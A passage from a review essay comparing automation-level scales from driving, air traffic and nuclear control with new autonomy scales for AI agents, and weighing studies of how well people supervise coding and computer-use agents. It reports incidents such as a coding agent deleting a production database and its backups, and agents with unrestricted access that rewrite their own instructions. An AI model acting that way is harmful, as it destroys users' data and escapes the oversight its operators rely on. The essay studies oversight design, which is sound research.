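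The AgeLab researchers suggested telling the public only whether they are "driving" or "riding", with "driving" covering everything designed with a driver in the seat. Airlines did something similar when they kept only the two ends of their scales. The drawback is that a level 3 driver who is allowed to read a book until the car raises an alert would get the same label as someone who must watch the road constantly.

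SAE has instead reworded its short descriptions of the levels. Its 2021 edition called level 2 "Partial Driving Automation", which describes only the car. The 2026 summary describes it as support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". SAE says the change is meant to make the differences between levels easier to understand, and warns that the short descriptions are not the definitions. The new wording addresses Canellas and Haga's complaint that the names describe only what the automation can do. Repeating the AgeLab survey with the new wording would be a cheap way to find out whether drivers understand it better.

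### Agreeing on words and designing for people

Kaber treats the adoption of J3016 as evidence that levels are useful, and he is right about their use in writing laws and specifications. A law on level 3 cars needs a boundary that manufacturers and officials will draw in the same place, even if that boundary can't be used to predict how drivers will behave. China's regulators can use levels 3 and 4 to decide which cars their standard covers, then set the safety requirements separately.

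SAE defines each level by the role the driver is expected to have, whatever the driver actually does. In SAE's own example, someone who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver at level 1. That rule helps courts decide who was responsible, but a designer deciding how loud an alert should be, or how early it should sound, needs to know how many drivers will have stopped watching the road.

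SAE doesn't claim to answer such questions. It says that J3016 is descriptive, imposes no requirements and, in the 2026 edition, "is not a safety standard". SAE comes closest to giving it a design role when it hopes the standard will provide a framework for specifications. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that Kaber himself called the standard a social construct, meaning that its stakeholders agreed on it. Such agreement can make a vocabulary successful even if it doesn't describe people accurately.

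To show that J3016 also helps designers, someone would have to find that drivers cope better with cars or prototypes from teams that used the levels than with those from teams that didn't. Wide adoption doesn't show that J3016 helps designers, because companies have to learn the levels to deal with regulators whether or not the levels improve their cars.

### Engineers who still design with levels

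Some engineers do use levels to make design decisions. A National Academies panel used them in *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which recommended high levels of automated decision-making for tasks with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier tasks, it recommended that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option, unless designers could prevent problems such as the loss of vigilance, skills and situation awareness. A designer could act on this rule, which would be hard to state so briefly without some notion of levels.

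Airbus's defence division has since developed a scale for similar work. In *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024) accept many of the objections to earlier scales, including that those scales treat cooperation as a choice between person and machine and handle changing conditions badly. They keep levels because engineers still have to work out what the person and the computer are each doing and how the two depend on each other.

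Their framework combines the four stages with six levels, from 0 (no support) to 5 (full automation). The designer breaks the work into tasks, identifies the stages each task involves, and uses a decision tree to choose a level for each stage. A task that involves all four stages has 6⁴, or 1,296, possible profiles.

They apply it to a tool that helps air traffic controllers put arriving aircraft in order.

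| Stage | Now | Possible future version |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 3: the system gathers data by criteria the controller can change | 3 |
| Analysing it | 5: the system calculates the sequence and arrival times | 5 |
| Choosing an action | 2: the system preselects advice, such as losing two minutes, for approval | 3: the system's choice goes ahead unless the controller vetoes it |
| Carrying it out | 0: the controller instructs the aircrew | 4: the system sends the arrival time to the aircraft, and the controller can monitor it |

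The Airbus team tightened some of the definitions that critics had attacked. At level 3, for example, the controller must have "adequate time to veto", which rules out a half-second warning, though the designer still has to decide how long is adequate.

Other definitions fit less well. Level 5 is defined as a function "completely decoupled from human", yet in the example the controller reads the results of the level 5 analysis and acts on them. Using the same six labels for every stage makes the scale easier to learn, but decoupling a person from an analysis is very different from decoupling them from an action.

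In the example's future version, the controller goes from giving instructions to vetoing and monitoring. Ruscio and colleagues recognise that automating actions can create new supervision work of this kind, but the framework's levels don't indicate how well controllers would do it. They planned to validate the framework and use data to improve its predictions of performance. So in 2024, a team that designs with levels still lacked the evidence that Kaber's critics had asked for.

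In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) divided a decision ladder into levels of automation and used them to build designs with different degrees of automation. They compared the designs in a simulation of controlling water and steam in a steam generator. The designs with the best combined results were D7, in which the operator consents to the computer's actions, and D8, which they call high automation.

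A scale can be useful in design, as it was here, by giving engineers an ordered set of alternatives to choose among by experiment. But a combined score could hide a lumberjack effect. The result also applies to only one task, so an engineer automating a different part of the plant could borrow the list of designs but would have to run the comparison again.

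## The autonomy levels now proposed for AI agents

The developer of an AI agent faces much the same choice as an engineer who automates a control room. The agent may be able to search the web, run code, send email and edit a database, and the developer has to decide which of these it does alone and when it stops for a person. Since 2023 researchers have proposed a number of scales for agent autonomy to describe such arrangements. Most have five or six levels, and several borrow the numbering of SAE's driving levels, but "level 3" can mean quite different things on different scales.

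### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role they leave to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and can be another AI agent.

The proposed levels separate autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which depends partly on the tools it can use. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

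To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels. At each level, the agent has the same model, tools and environment, and it can operate a computer's screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user also makes the same request each time, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

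| Level and user's role | How the work gets done | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| L1. Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries and code, and summarises reports on request | Everything; the agent acts on its own suggestions only if the user approves |
| L2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
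| L3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which areas to explore and whether its references are reliable | The user can comment, request changes and pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| L4. Approver | The agent chooses sources and datasets. It asks for passwords, and for a yes or no on the format of the report | The user lists actions that need approval beforehand, then answers when asked |
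| L5. Observer | The agent does everything and delivers a finished report | The user can read the activity logs and switch the agent off |

The differences are clearest when the agent meets an obstacle. At L2 it tells the user that an article is behind a paywall, and the user decides whether to skip it. At L4 it asks for a password when it reaches a login screen, but otherwise ignores articles it can't open. At L5 it keeps trying or changes its approach, so a user who needed that article might find out only from the logs that it was missing.

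Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work, L2 for people who want to keep practising a skill, and L4 for work with many minor decisions. They don't treat a higher level as better. They think the risks of L5 may usually outweigh the benefits, though it might suit sealed-off test environments or tasks where the user's input would worsen the result. The advice is sensible, but it is based on reasoning about one imagined agent, not on trials with users.

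### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues suggest issuing "autonomy certificates" based on the levels. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluator METR, or a company.

1. The developer submits a working agent with an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
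2. The issuer tests the agent privately.
3. If the tests support the case, the issuer grants the certificate, which other developers and agents can read.
4. The developer renews the certificate when the agent's specifications or environment change. A new tool that can alter a database, for example, creates new occasions for asking approval.

Certificates could help developers combine agents. A team of only L1 agents would wait for orders, while L5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or check them easily. Feng and colleagues also think certificates could improve the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously is a warning sign. They point out that an L4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none. But this example also suggests that an agent's certified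 level may be a poor guide to its risk.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated L5. If it doesn't, the user starts giving approvals and rejections, as at L4, and then becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needed to succeed.

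This procedure partly measures capability again. A weak agent whose developer gave it no way to consult anyone would fail the first round on hard tasks, and so couldn't earn the L5 rating that fits its design. The certificate also sets a ceiling on the agent's autonomy, which requires evidence that the agent never goes ahead when it should have asked. A test of how much help the agent needs to succeed doesn't provide that evidence, so the issuer would have to look separately for actions the agent took without permission.

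### Scales adapted from driving

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapt SAE's levels to agents in general. Several more specialised papers also adapt them.

| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Mirsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system acts only as a person dictates | It follows fixed steps, like a factory arm that carries on when a part is missing |
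| 1 | It does one automated task, and the person directly oversees the others | It supports what a person does, like a grammar checker |
| 2 | It does a range of tasks, and the person stays ready to take control | It does well-defined subtasks alone, like a robot vacuum cleaner |
| 3 | It does most tasks, but needs the person's input for critical decisions | It works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control, like a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
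| 4 | It does all tasks in certain circumstances, and the person oversees it in others | It works alone continuously, but a person can override it, like a robot in a fenced warehouse |
| 5 | It does all tasks without oversight or control | It works alone in all conditions, like a system that runs a farm from planting to harvest |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank autonomy mainly by the range of tasks a system performs. This works for cars because driving consists of a few known functions. A general-purpose agent has no fixed set of functions, so whether it does "the majority of tasks" depends on how someone divides up the work. For example, planning a trip could count as one task or twenty.

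"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" rates an agent on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, how many kinds of task it can handle, and its efficacy. The efficacy rating combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, reached through human intermediaries, or physical. An agent with minor effects in the physical world gets the same efficacy rating, E.3, as one with intermediate effects through human intermediaries. Each agent therefore has a profile of four ratings, much as an automated system has a level of automation for each stage in the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues.

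Mirsky wants agents that can refuse instructions, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into traffic. Mirsky also lists what disobedience would look like at each level. At L3 an agent might temporarily take control from a person, and at L4 a warehouse robot might break through its fence to remove explosives from a fire. Mirsky rates a guide dog's refusal to cross a road as L2 and pulling its handler away from an obstacle as L3, so a level can describe a single act as well as a whole agent.

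The most important boundary on Mirsky's scale is between L2 and L3, where an agent must recognise the limits of its own competence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied this test to agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files. It placed them at L2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that carries on without asking ranks higher because its user is less involved. The same dangerous behaviour could therefore rank low on Mirsky's scale and high on Feng's.

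Scales for particular kinds of agent vary even more. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses six levels, based on SAE's, for agents that manage and analyse data. Human supervision ends at L4, and L5 is reserved for agents that invent new methods, so the last step ranks ability rather than supervision. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels for medical agents: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, assigns its five levels to the test tasks.

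### Capability and permission

Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind linked autonomy to capability in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Morris and her colleagues hoped their levels would provide a common language, as the levels of driving automation had. Their autonomy scale starts with no AI at level 0, then moves through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent at level 5.

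According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, greater capability "unlocks" new ways for people and AI to work together but doesn't determine which one to use. Feng and colleagues argue that capable models can be useful at every level of autonomy, including the lowest. The two scales also use "consultant" in opposite ways, for the AI at Morris's level 2 and for the person at Feng's L3.

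Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, give a system two ratings in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What it may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or reason simply when called | Do a limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Advise, while people carry out every action |
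| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | Carry out several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to undo them or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving single actions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring and adapting | Act within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, and its permission level can be no higher than that rating. They then lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

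One of ExxonMobil's systems finds gaps in drilling data, works out the cause and starts a repair job. Each of its agents rates C3, but together they pursue a larger goal, so the whole system rates C4. The company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps oil-field engineers, who have about 20,000 reports a year to review. It rates C3 but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

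These cases show that a company can apply the two ratings and that the ratings sometimes differ, but not that they prevent accidents. Zheng and colleagues leave to future work how much reviewers vary in assigning levels. The order of the permission levels is also debatable, since a system at A1 may carry out a small task while one at A2 may only advise.

ExxonMobil's cap on permission conflicts with the approach of Feng and colleagues, whose calculator agent runs unattended because its work is simple. ExxonMobil's rules would not let a system that can only do simple calculations run unattended, even if its mistakes were harmless.

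Other recent proposals also separate autonomy from related properties. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts Feng's five levels and adds five levels of agency, which rise with what an agent can affect. Reversibility falls under agency, because a deleted file is no easier to recover if a person approved the deletion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels for AI systems that do research, and recommends that developers report capability, reliability and risk separately from autonomy.

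### Levels in official and company frameworks

The clearest official set of levels appears in the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), a working paper that aims to clarify terms and inform policy. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, reproduce its four levels of "action autonomy":

- **None:** the system recommends, and only a person decides whether to act.
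- **Low:** the system suggests an action and proceeds if a person approves.
- **Medium:** the system acts unless a person stops it.
- **High:** the system acts without human involvement.

These closely match the upper four of the five levels that Endsley and Kiris tested in 1995.

Other official texts mention levels without ranking agents in this way. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a study of the law on agentic AI, quotes the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". It criticises such language in the Act and in frameworks from a US standards agency and Singapore, arguing that agents differ from earlier software in their architecture and not just in degree. This criticism differs from the human factors one. A regulator could accept that agents are a new kind of software and still need to specify how often an agent must ask for approval.

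*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) turns Feng's levels into risk tiers for organisations that build their own agents. L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium, and L5 as high. The framework also scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve risk dimensions, such as how far harm could spread and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. Any score of 3 puts the agent in the high tier, and the low tier requires a 1 on every dimension. One dimension already covers human supervision, so Feng's level rarely changes the result. It most clearly affects an L5 agent that scores below 3 on all twelve dimensions.

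Google DeepMind's more recent work has focused on capability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) follows up the 2023 framework with a taxonomy of the mental abilities that an AGI system should match. This taxonomy could help people measure a system's capabilities, but not decide how much autonomy to give it.

### The scales side by side

None of the scales below predicts how well people will supervise an agent at each level, or how quickly they will notice its mistakes.

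| Scale | What it ranks | What receives the rank | What it says about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | An agent as designed, in a given environment | Raises questions, such as how to stop users approving without thinking |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The range of tasks done without direction | A system, as one part of a profile | Higher autonomy means less human direction or oversight |
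| Mirsky | Independence from a human teammate, including who may hand over or override | An agent, or sometimes one act | Assumes at L3 that someone can take over |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability and permission, separately | A whole application | Says where failures will come from, such as bad advice at A2 and design errors at A4 |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | A way of working with AI | Links levels to risks, such as over-reliance at level 1 |
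| OECD | Who decides whether an action goes ahead | A system's way of acting | Nothing in the definitions |

Zheng and colleagues come close to a prediction when they write that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation at A2. But that statement doesn't specify how often reviewers will catch one, especially after months of good recommendations. The risks that Morris and colleagues associate with their levels also include emotional attachment to AI companions and mass job losses. These are claims about how AI affects people's lives, and they would be hard to test in an experiment on one design.

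### Feng's roles on Sheridan's scale

Sheridan and Verplank ranked ways of handling a single elementary decision, while Feng and colleagues rank an agent's behaviour over a whole request. Each role in Feng and colleagues' scheme therefore corresponds, at best, to a group of Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

| Feng's role | Nearest levels of 1978 | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 to 5 | Offering several search queries, recommending one and running one after approval all count as L1 |
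| Collaborator | 1 for the user's share, about 7 for the agent's | Sheridan has no level for two parties doing different parts of a job at the same time |
| Consultant | About 5 for the plan, 7 for many of the steps | The person advises and the computer decides, whereas on Sheridan's scale any advice comes from the computer |
| Approver | 5 for the actions that need approval, 7 or 8 for the rest | One agent is at two or more levels during the same request |
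| Observer | About 8 | The user can stop the whole agent but can't veto a single action |

The word "approve" is the easiest to misread. At level 5 of Sheridan's ten-level scale, the person approves the decision in question. Feng and colleagues place the approver at level 4 of five (L4) because most decisions never reach the user. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and the user has asked to approve three kinds, which come up six times. The agent takes the other 194 without asking. If the user had listed every kind of action, the agent would stop 200 times and still fit much of the description of L4. Yet Feng and colleagues say elsewhere that an agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy.

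Sheridan's level 6, at which the computer announces an action and leaves time for a veto, has no clear place among the five roles. A collaborator can take over and a consultant can pause the agent, but neither role depends on a warning. A developer whose agent announces that it will send an email in ten seconds would have trouble choosing one of these roles, though the OECD's medium level describes that agent well.

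Sheridan's level 10, where the computer decides whether to do the job at all, is also missing, because all five roles begin with a user's request. The data agents that Zhu, Wang and colleagues place at their L4 come closer to it, because they look for problems nobody has asked about.

A shorter scale may lose little in some fields. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the 2000 version of the ten-level scale to tools that help people explore data with charts. It found only five of the levels in use. At the highest of these, the system acts and then informs the person.

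### What the authors say about the human factors dispute

Feng and colleagues ask how to keep an approver from "meaningless rubber stamping", which is one of the main subjects of the argument over Sheridan's scale. They don't discuss the scale or that argument. They present the problem as an open question for agent developers, although human factors researchers have spent decades studying people who supervise automation.

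Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the review by Vagia and colleagues and SAE's standard as precedents for a scale, but don't mention the critics when they discuss autonomy. Mirsky compares the new levels with ten "levels of robot autonomy", credited to Jenay Beer and colleagues. The ten names, from "manual control" and "action support" to "full automation", are the ones in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 taxonomy. Mirsky remarks that those levels focus more on allocating functions between person and robot, but doesn't discuss whether such levels predict anything.

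Liu and colleagues trace automation levels from Sheridan and Verplank through Parasuraman and colleagues to SAE, and present SAE's driving levels as proof that regulation can be based on a scale. Zhu, Wang and colleagues go further, writing that SAE's standard has proved effective in "grounding public discourse", though the AgeLab survey of how people understand those levels suggests otherwise.

*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reports Shneiderman's case against one-dimensional scales but keeps the ten levels of automation, pairing them with levels of agent autonomy in a table.

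Zheng and colleagues recommend Sheridan and Verplank's report to readers who want to refine the boundaries between levels, but don't mention that Sheridan later denied having meant levels as a prescription for design. Their system works with drilling data, and drilling engineers had rejected levels as a design aid by 2014. ExxonMobil's use of levels is compatible with that rejection, because the company uses them to decide how much supervision a system needs, while the engineers had wanted help designing the automation itself.

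## Which side's arguments hold for AI agents

Suppose a company gives its programmers a coding agent. The agent can read any file in a project without asking, and it can run the project's tests, which check whether the code does what it should. It needs the programmer's approval for each edit, and it is not allowed to publish code for customers to use. On bigger jobs, it can start sub-agents to do parts of the work. A programmer asks it to fix a bug that charges some customers twice.

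Many programmers already use agents like this one, so there are now data on some of the disputed points. On the others, people who apply the human factors arguments to agents are inferring from definitions or from older machines.

### One level for the whole agent

A designer who wants a single rank for this agent gets different answers from different scales.

| Scale | Likely rank | Reason |
|---|---|---|
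| Feng and colleagues | L4, or perhaps L1 | The agent plans alone and asks about one kind of action (L4), but changes no code until the user approves (L1) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 3 | It does most of the work and needs a person for critical decisions |
| Mirsky | L2 or L3 | The rank depends on whether the agent recognises when a job is beyond it |
| Zheng and colleagues | Permission A3, capability about C4 | Edits need approval and are easy to undo; advanced coding agents are an example of C4 |
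| OECD | None for the whole agent | Edits are at "low", while reading and testing are at "high" |

The scales differ partly because, as Lassiter and Bent note, some rank how an agent performs tasks while others rank its role or the user's. A single rank also omits what a designer most needs to know, which is what the user has to decide and what happens if the user decides wrongly. Suppose the company changes two settings, so that the agent edits freely but asks before it publishes. The agent could still be L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. But the programmer now approves one finished change instead of forty small edits, and if the programmer approves a mistake, it reaches customers.

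Mirsky's L2 doesn't indicate how much damage an agent could do. The real agents that *Agents of Chaos* placed at L2 had unrestricted access to the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. The coding agent in the example can't change a file without permission, but it would also be at L2 if it couldn't tell when to hand a job back. The rank is correct by Mirsky's definition, and it fits the finding that the real agents rarely used the features that let them work unprompted and usually asked for detailed instructions.

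Miller's objection to giving a whole system one rank therefore holds for agents. This is an inference from how the scales define their levels and does not depend on data about people.

### A level for each function

Ranking each function separately works much better.

| Function | Who decides | Nearest 1978 level | OECD level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | The agent | 7 or 8 | High |
| Edit files | The programmer approves each edit | 5 | Low |
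| Run tests | The agent, which reports the results | 7 | High |
| Publish | The programmer alone | 1 to 4 | None |
| Start sub-agents | The agent | 7 or 8 | High |

A designer can turn this table almost directly into software settings. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already enforces "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules for particular tools, commands and file locations.

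However, the functions are less separate than they appear in the table. Running a test means running code, and that code could delete a database or send files to a stranger. If the programmer approves an edit to a test without reading it, the agent can do through the test what it is not allowed to do directly. Users' settings show how easily this happens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some commands. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs that run code in languages such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice.

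The entry for sub-agents leaves out even more, such as whether a sub-agent inherits the ban on publishing and whether five sub-agents will send the programmer five separate streams of edits to approve. Jamieson and Skraaning had the same difficulty when they looked for advice on how nuclear crews should deal with many automated agents.

Yan tested a design close to setting a separate level of automation for each function, using 113 participants who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of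 action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided everything and 54% for the group with the model. Only the difference between the group with rules and the group that decided everything remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules themselves let few overreaching actions through. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The group that decided everything approved 40% of the same actions.

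Setting rules may have made people feel that the screening was already done, but the study can't show this because the designs differed in several ways. Participants also had no real money at stake, and some approvals were hardly mistakes, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed. The result still matters for the coding agent, because setting edits to "ask" guarantees that a question appears but doesn't ensure that the programmer answers it well.

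### What an interdependence analysis adds

An interdependence analysis starts from what the job requires and what each party can contribute. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Capacity needed | Agent | Programmer | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what customers should pay | Knows only what the request and files state | Can supply missing rules | A list of the agent's assumptions, which the programmer can correct before any edits |
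| Judge an edit | Unreliable | Unreliable, but can catch some of the agent's mistakes | Each edit displayed beside the requirement it serves |
| Check the result | Can run the tests, which may miss a case | Can think of missing cases | A list of what the tests don't cover |
| Keep sub-agents from undoing each other's work | Unreliable | Can't watch them all, but can settle conflicts | One view of who is changing what, and a way to stop a single sub-agent |
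| Stop a destructive command | Unreliable | Too slow | Test data kept apart from real data, and backups the agent can't reach |

The last row resembles the case of the robot Atlas keeping its balance, where the operator was too far away to help. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion, but nobody could have interrupted it in time, so the designer has to limit what the agent can reach.

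The first row suggests involving the programmer before the editing starts, and some data support this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, so the figures don't show that they spot more errors in plans, but they do seem to engage more with them. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people oversaw agents on live websites in four ways. Problematic actions were less common when oversight centred on a plan, but people's ability to intervene once such an action was visible did not improve as much.

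Supervision also covers more than approvals. In Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 17 experienced developers described setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four requirements for effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, observing it, controlling it and intervening in time. These requirements overlap with the questions used in coactive design. Knowing each function's level of automation answers only part of the question about control.

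The critics' argument about coordination thus gives the designer of a coding agent several things to build. But no one has compared agents designed from such a table with agents designed from a list of permissions, so the claim that the table leads to safer agents is still an inference.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

The critics' argument with the best support from data on agents is Dekker and Woods's point that automation changes the work left to people. A programmer who used to write code now judges code that an agent wrote, and several studies have measured how well people do this.

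Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic's controlled test is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

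Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Each saw one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Still, a real programmer would have to be several times more careful than these testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

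Subtle errors are also hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in two. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who found the defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who didn't (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). Similarly, the programmer in the example sees that all the tests pass and approves a billing fix that still charges some customers twice.

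A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups are small, but the difference persisted after adjusting for task difficulty.

Better displays have had mixed results, as they did in nuclear control rooms. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The interdependence table recommends a similar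 list of assumptions, so it could also increase misplaced confidence.

People also lose track of agents they are watching. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants were unsure at times whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them. One participant didn't notice the agent adding four croissants to the shopping cart. This looks like the out-of-the-loop problem, appearing after minutes of use.

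Supervision can also work well. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people fell for these designs less often when supervising an agent. They were cautious and often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. This caution protects people from a bad purchase, but it would be an inefficient way to fix a billing fault.

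### How supervision changes with experience

Naikar criticized levels of automation for ignoring change over time, and usage data support her. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%. Experienced users appear to switch from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong.

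That could be a sensible way to supervise, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agents was unrelated to success at finding hidden defects, but people more skilled in the programming language did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%.

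In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners say they adjust their supervision to the task's risk and complexity and to time pressure, and watch less closely as their confidence grows. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have also changed the settings, either by switching off permission checks or by telling the agent to stop asking about commands. The company in the example may install an agent that asks about every edit and find a month later that many of its programmers have set it to never ask, in which case the level in the specification would no longer describe how people use the agent.

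Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the skills that supervision requires. This extends Bainbridge's argument, and they support it with studies of AI use in general, but none of the experiments above followed supervisors long enough to test it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved within a session. They fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also argue that formal descriptions of the user's changing role overlook the mental demands of each change, a criticism that seems to apply to the agent scales as written.

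### No test of the lumberjack effect so far

To test the lumberjack effect on agents, researchers would have to run the same agent at several levels of autonomy, score its routine work, and measure how well people recover after a failure. No known study does all this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for experiments that vary the timing and content of checkpoints and measure error detection, the quality of approvals and fatigue, which suggests that this research has barely begun.

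*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) uses three levels from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as experimental conditions.

| Study | What differed between conditions | What it measured | Why it doesn't test the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Four oversight strategies | Problematic actions and successful interventions | The strategies differ in more than the agent's level |
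| Yan | Three permission designs | Required actions completed, overreach blocked | People judged actions beforehand and had nothing to recover from |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Whether the agent's code was correct | Defects fixed | The agent's autonomy never changed |
| Anthropic | Human or automated review | Dangerous commands blocked | It compares reviewers, and nothing harmful ran |
| *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* | Three levels of autonomy | Privacy concerns and trust | Attitudes don't show how well people recover |

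Yan's figures weakly support the predicted trade-off. When a model handled some of the decisions, people completed more of the required actions (97% against 94%) and blocked fewer of the other actions (54% against 60%). But these differences are small, and Yan's main comparisons concern the group with rules.

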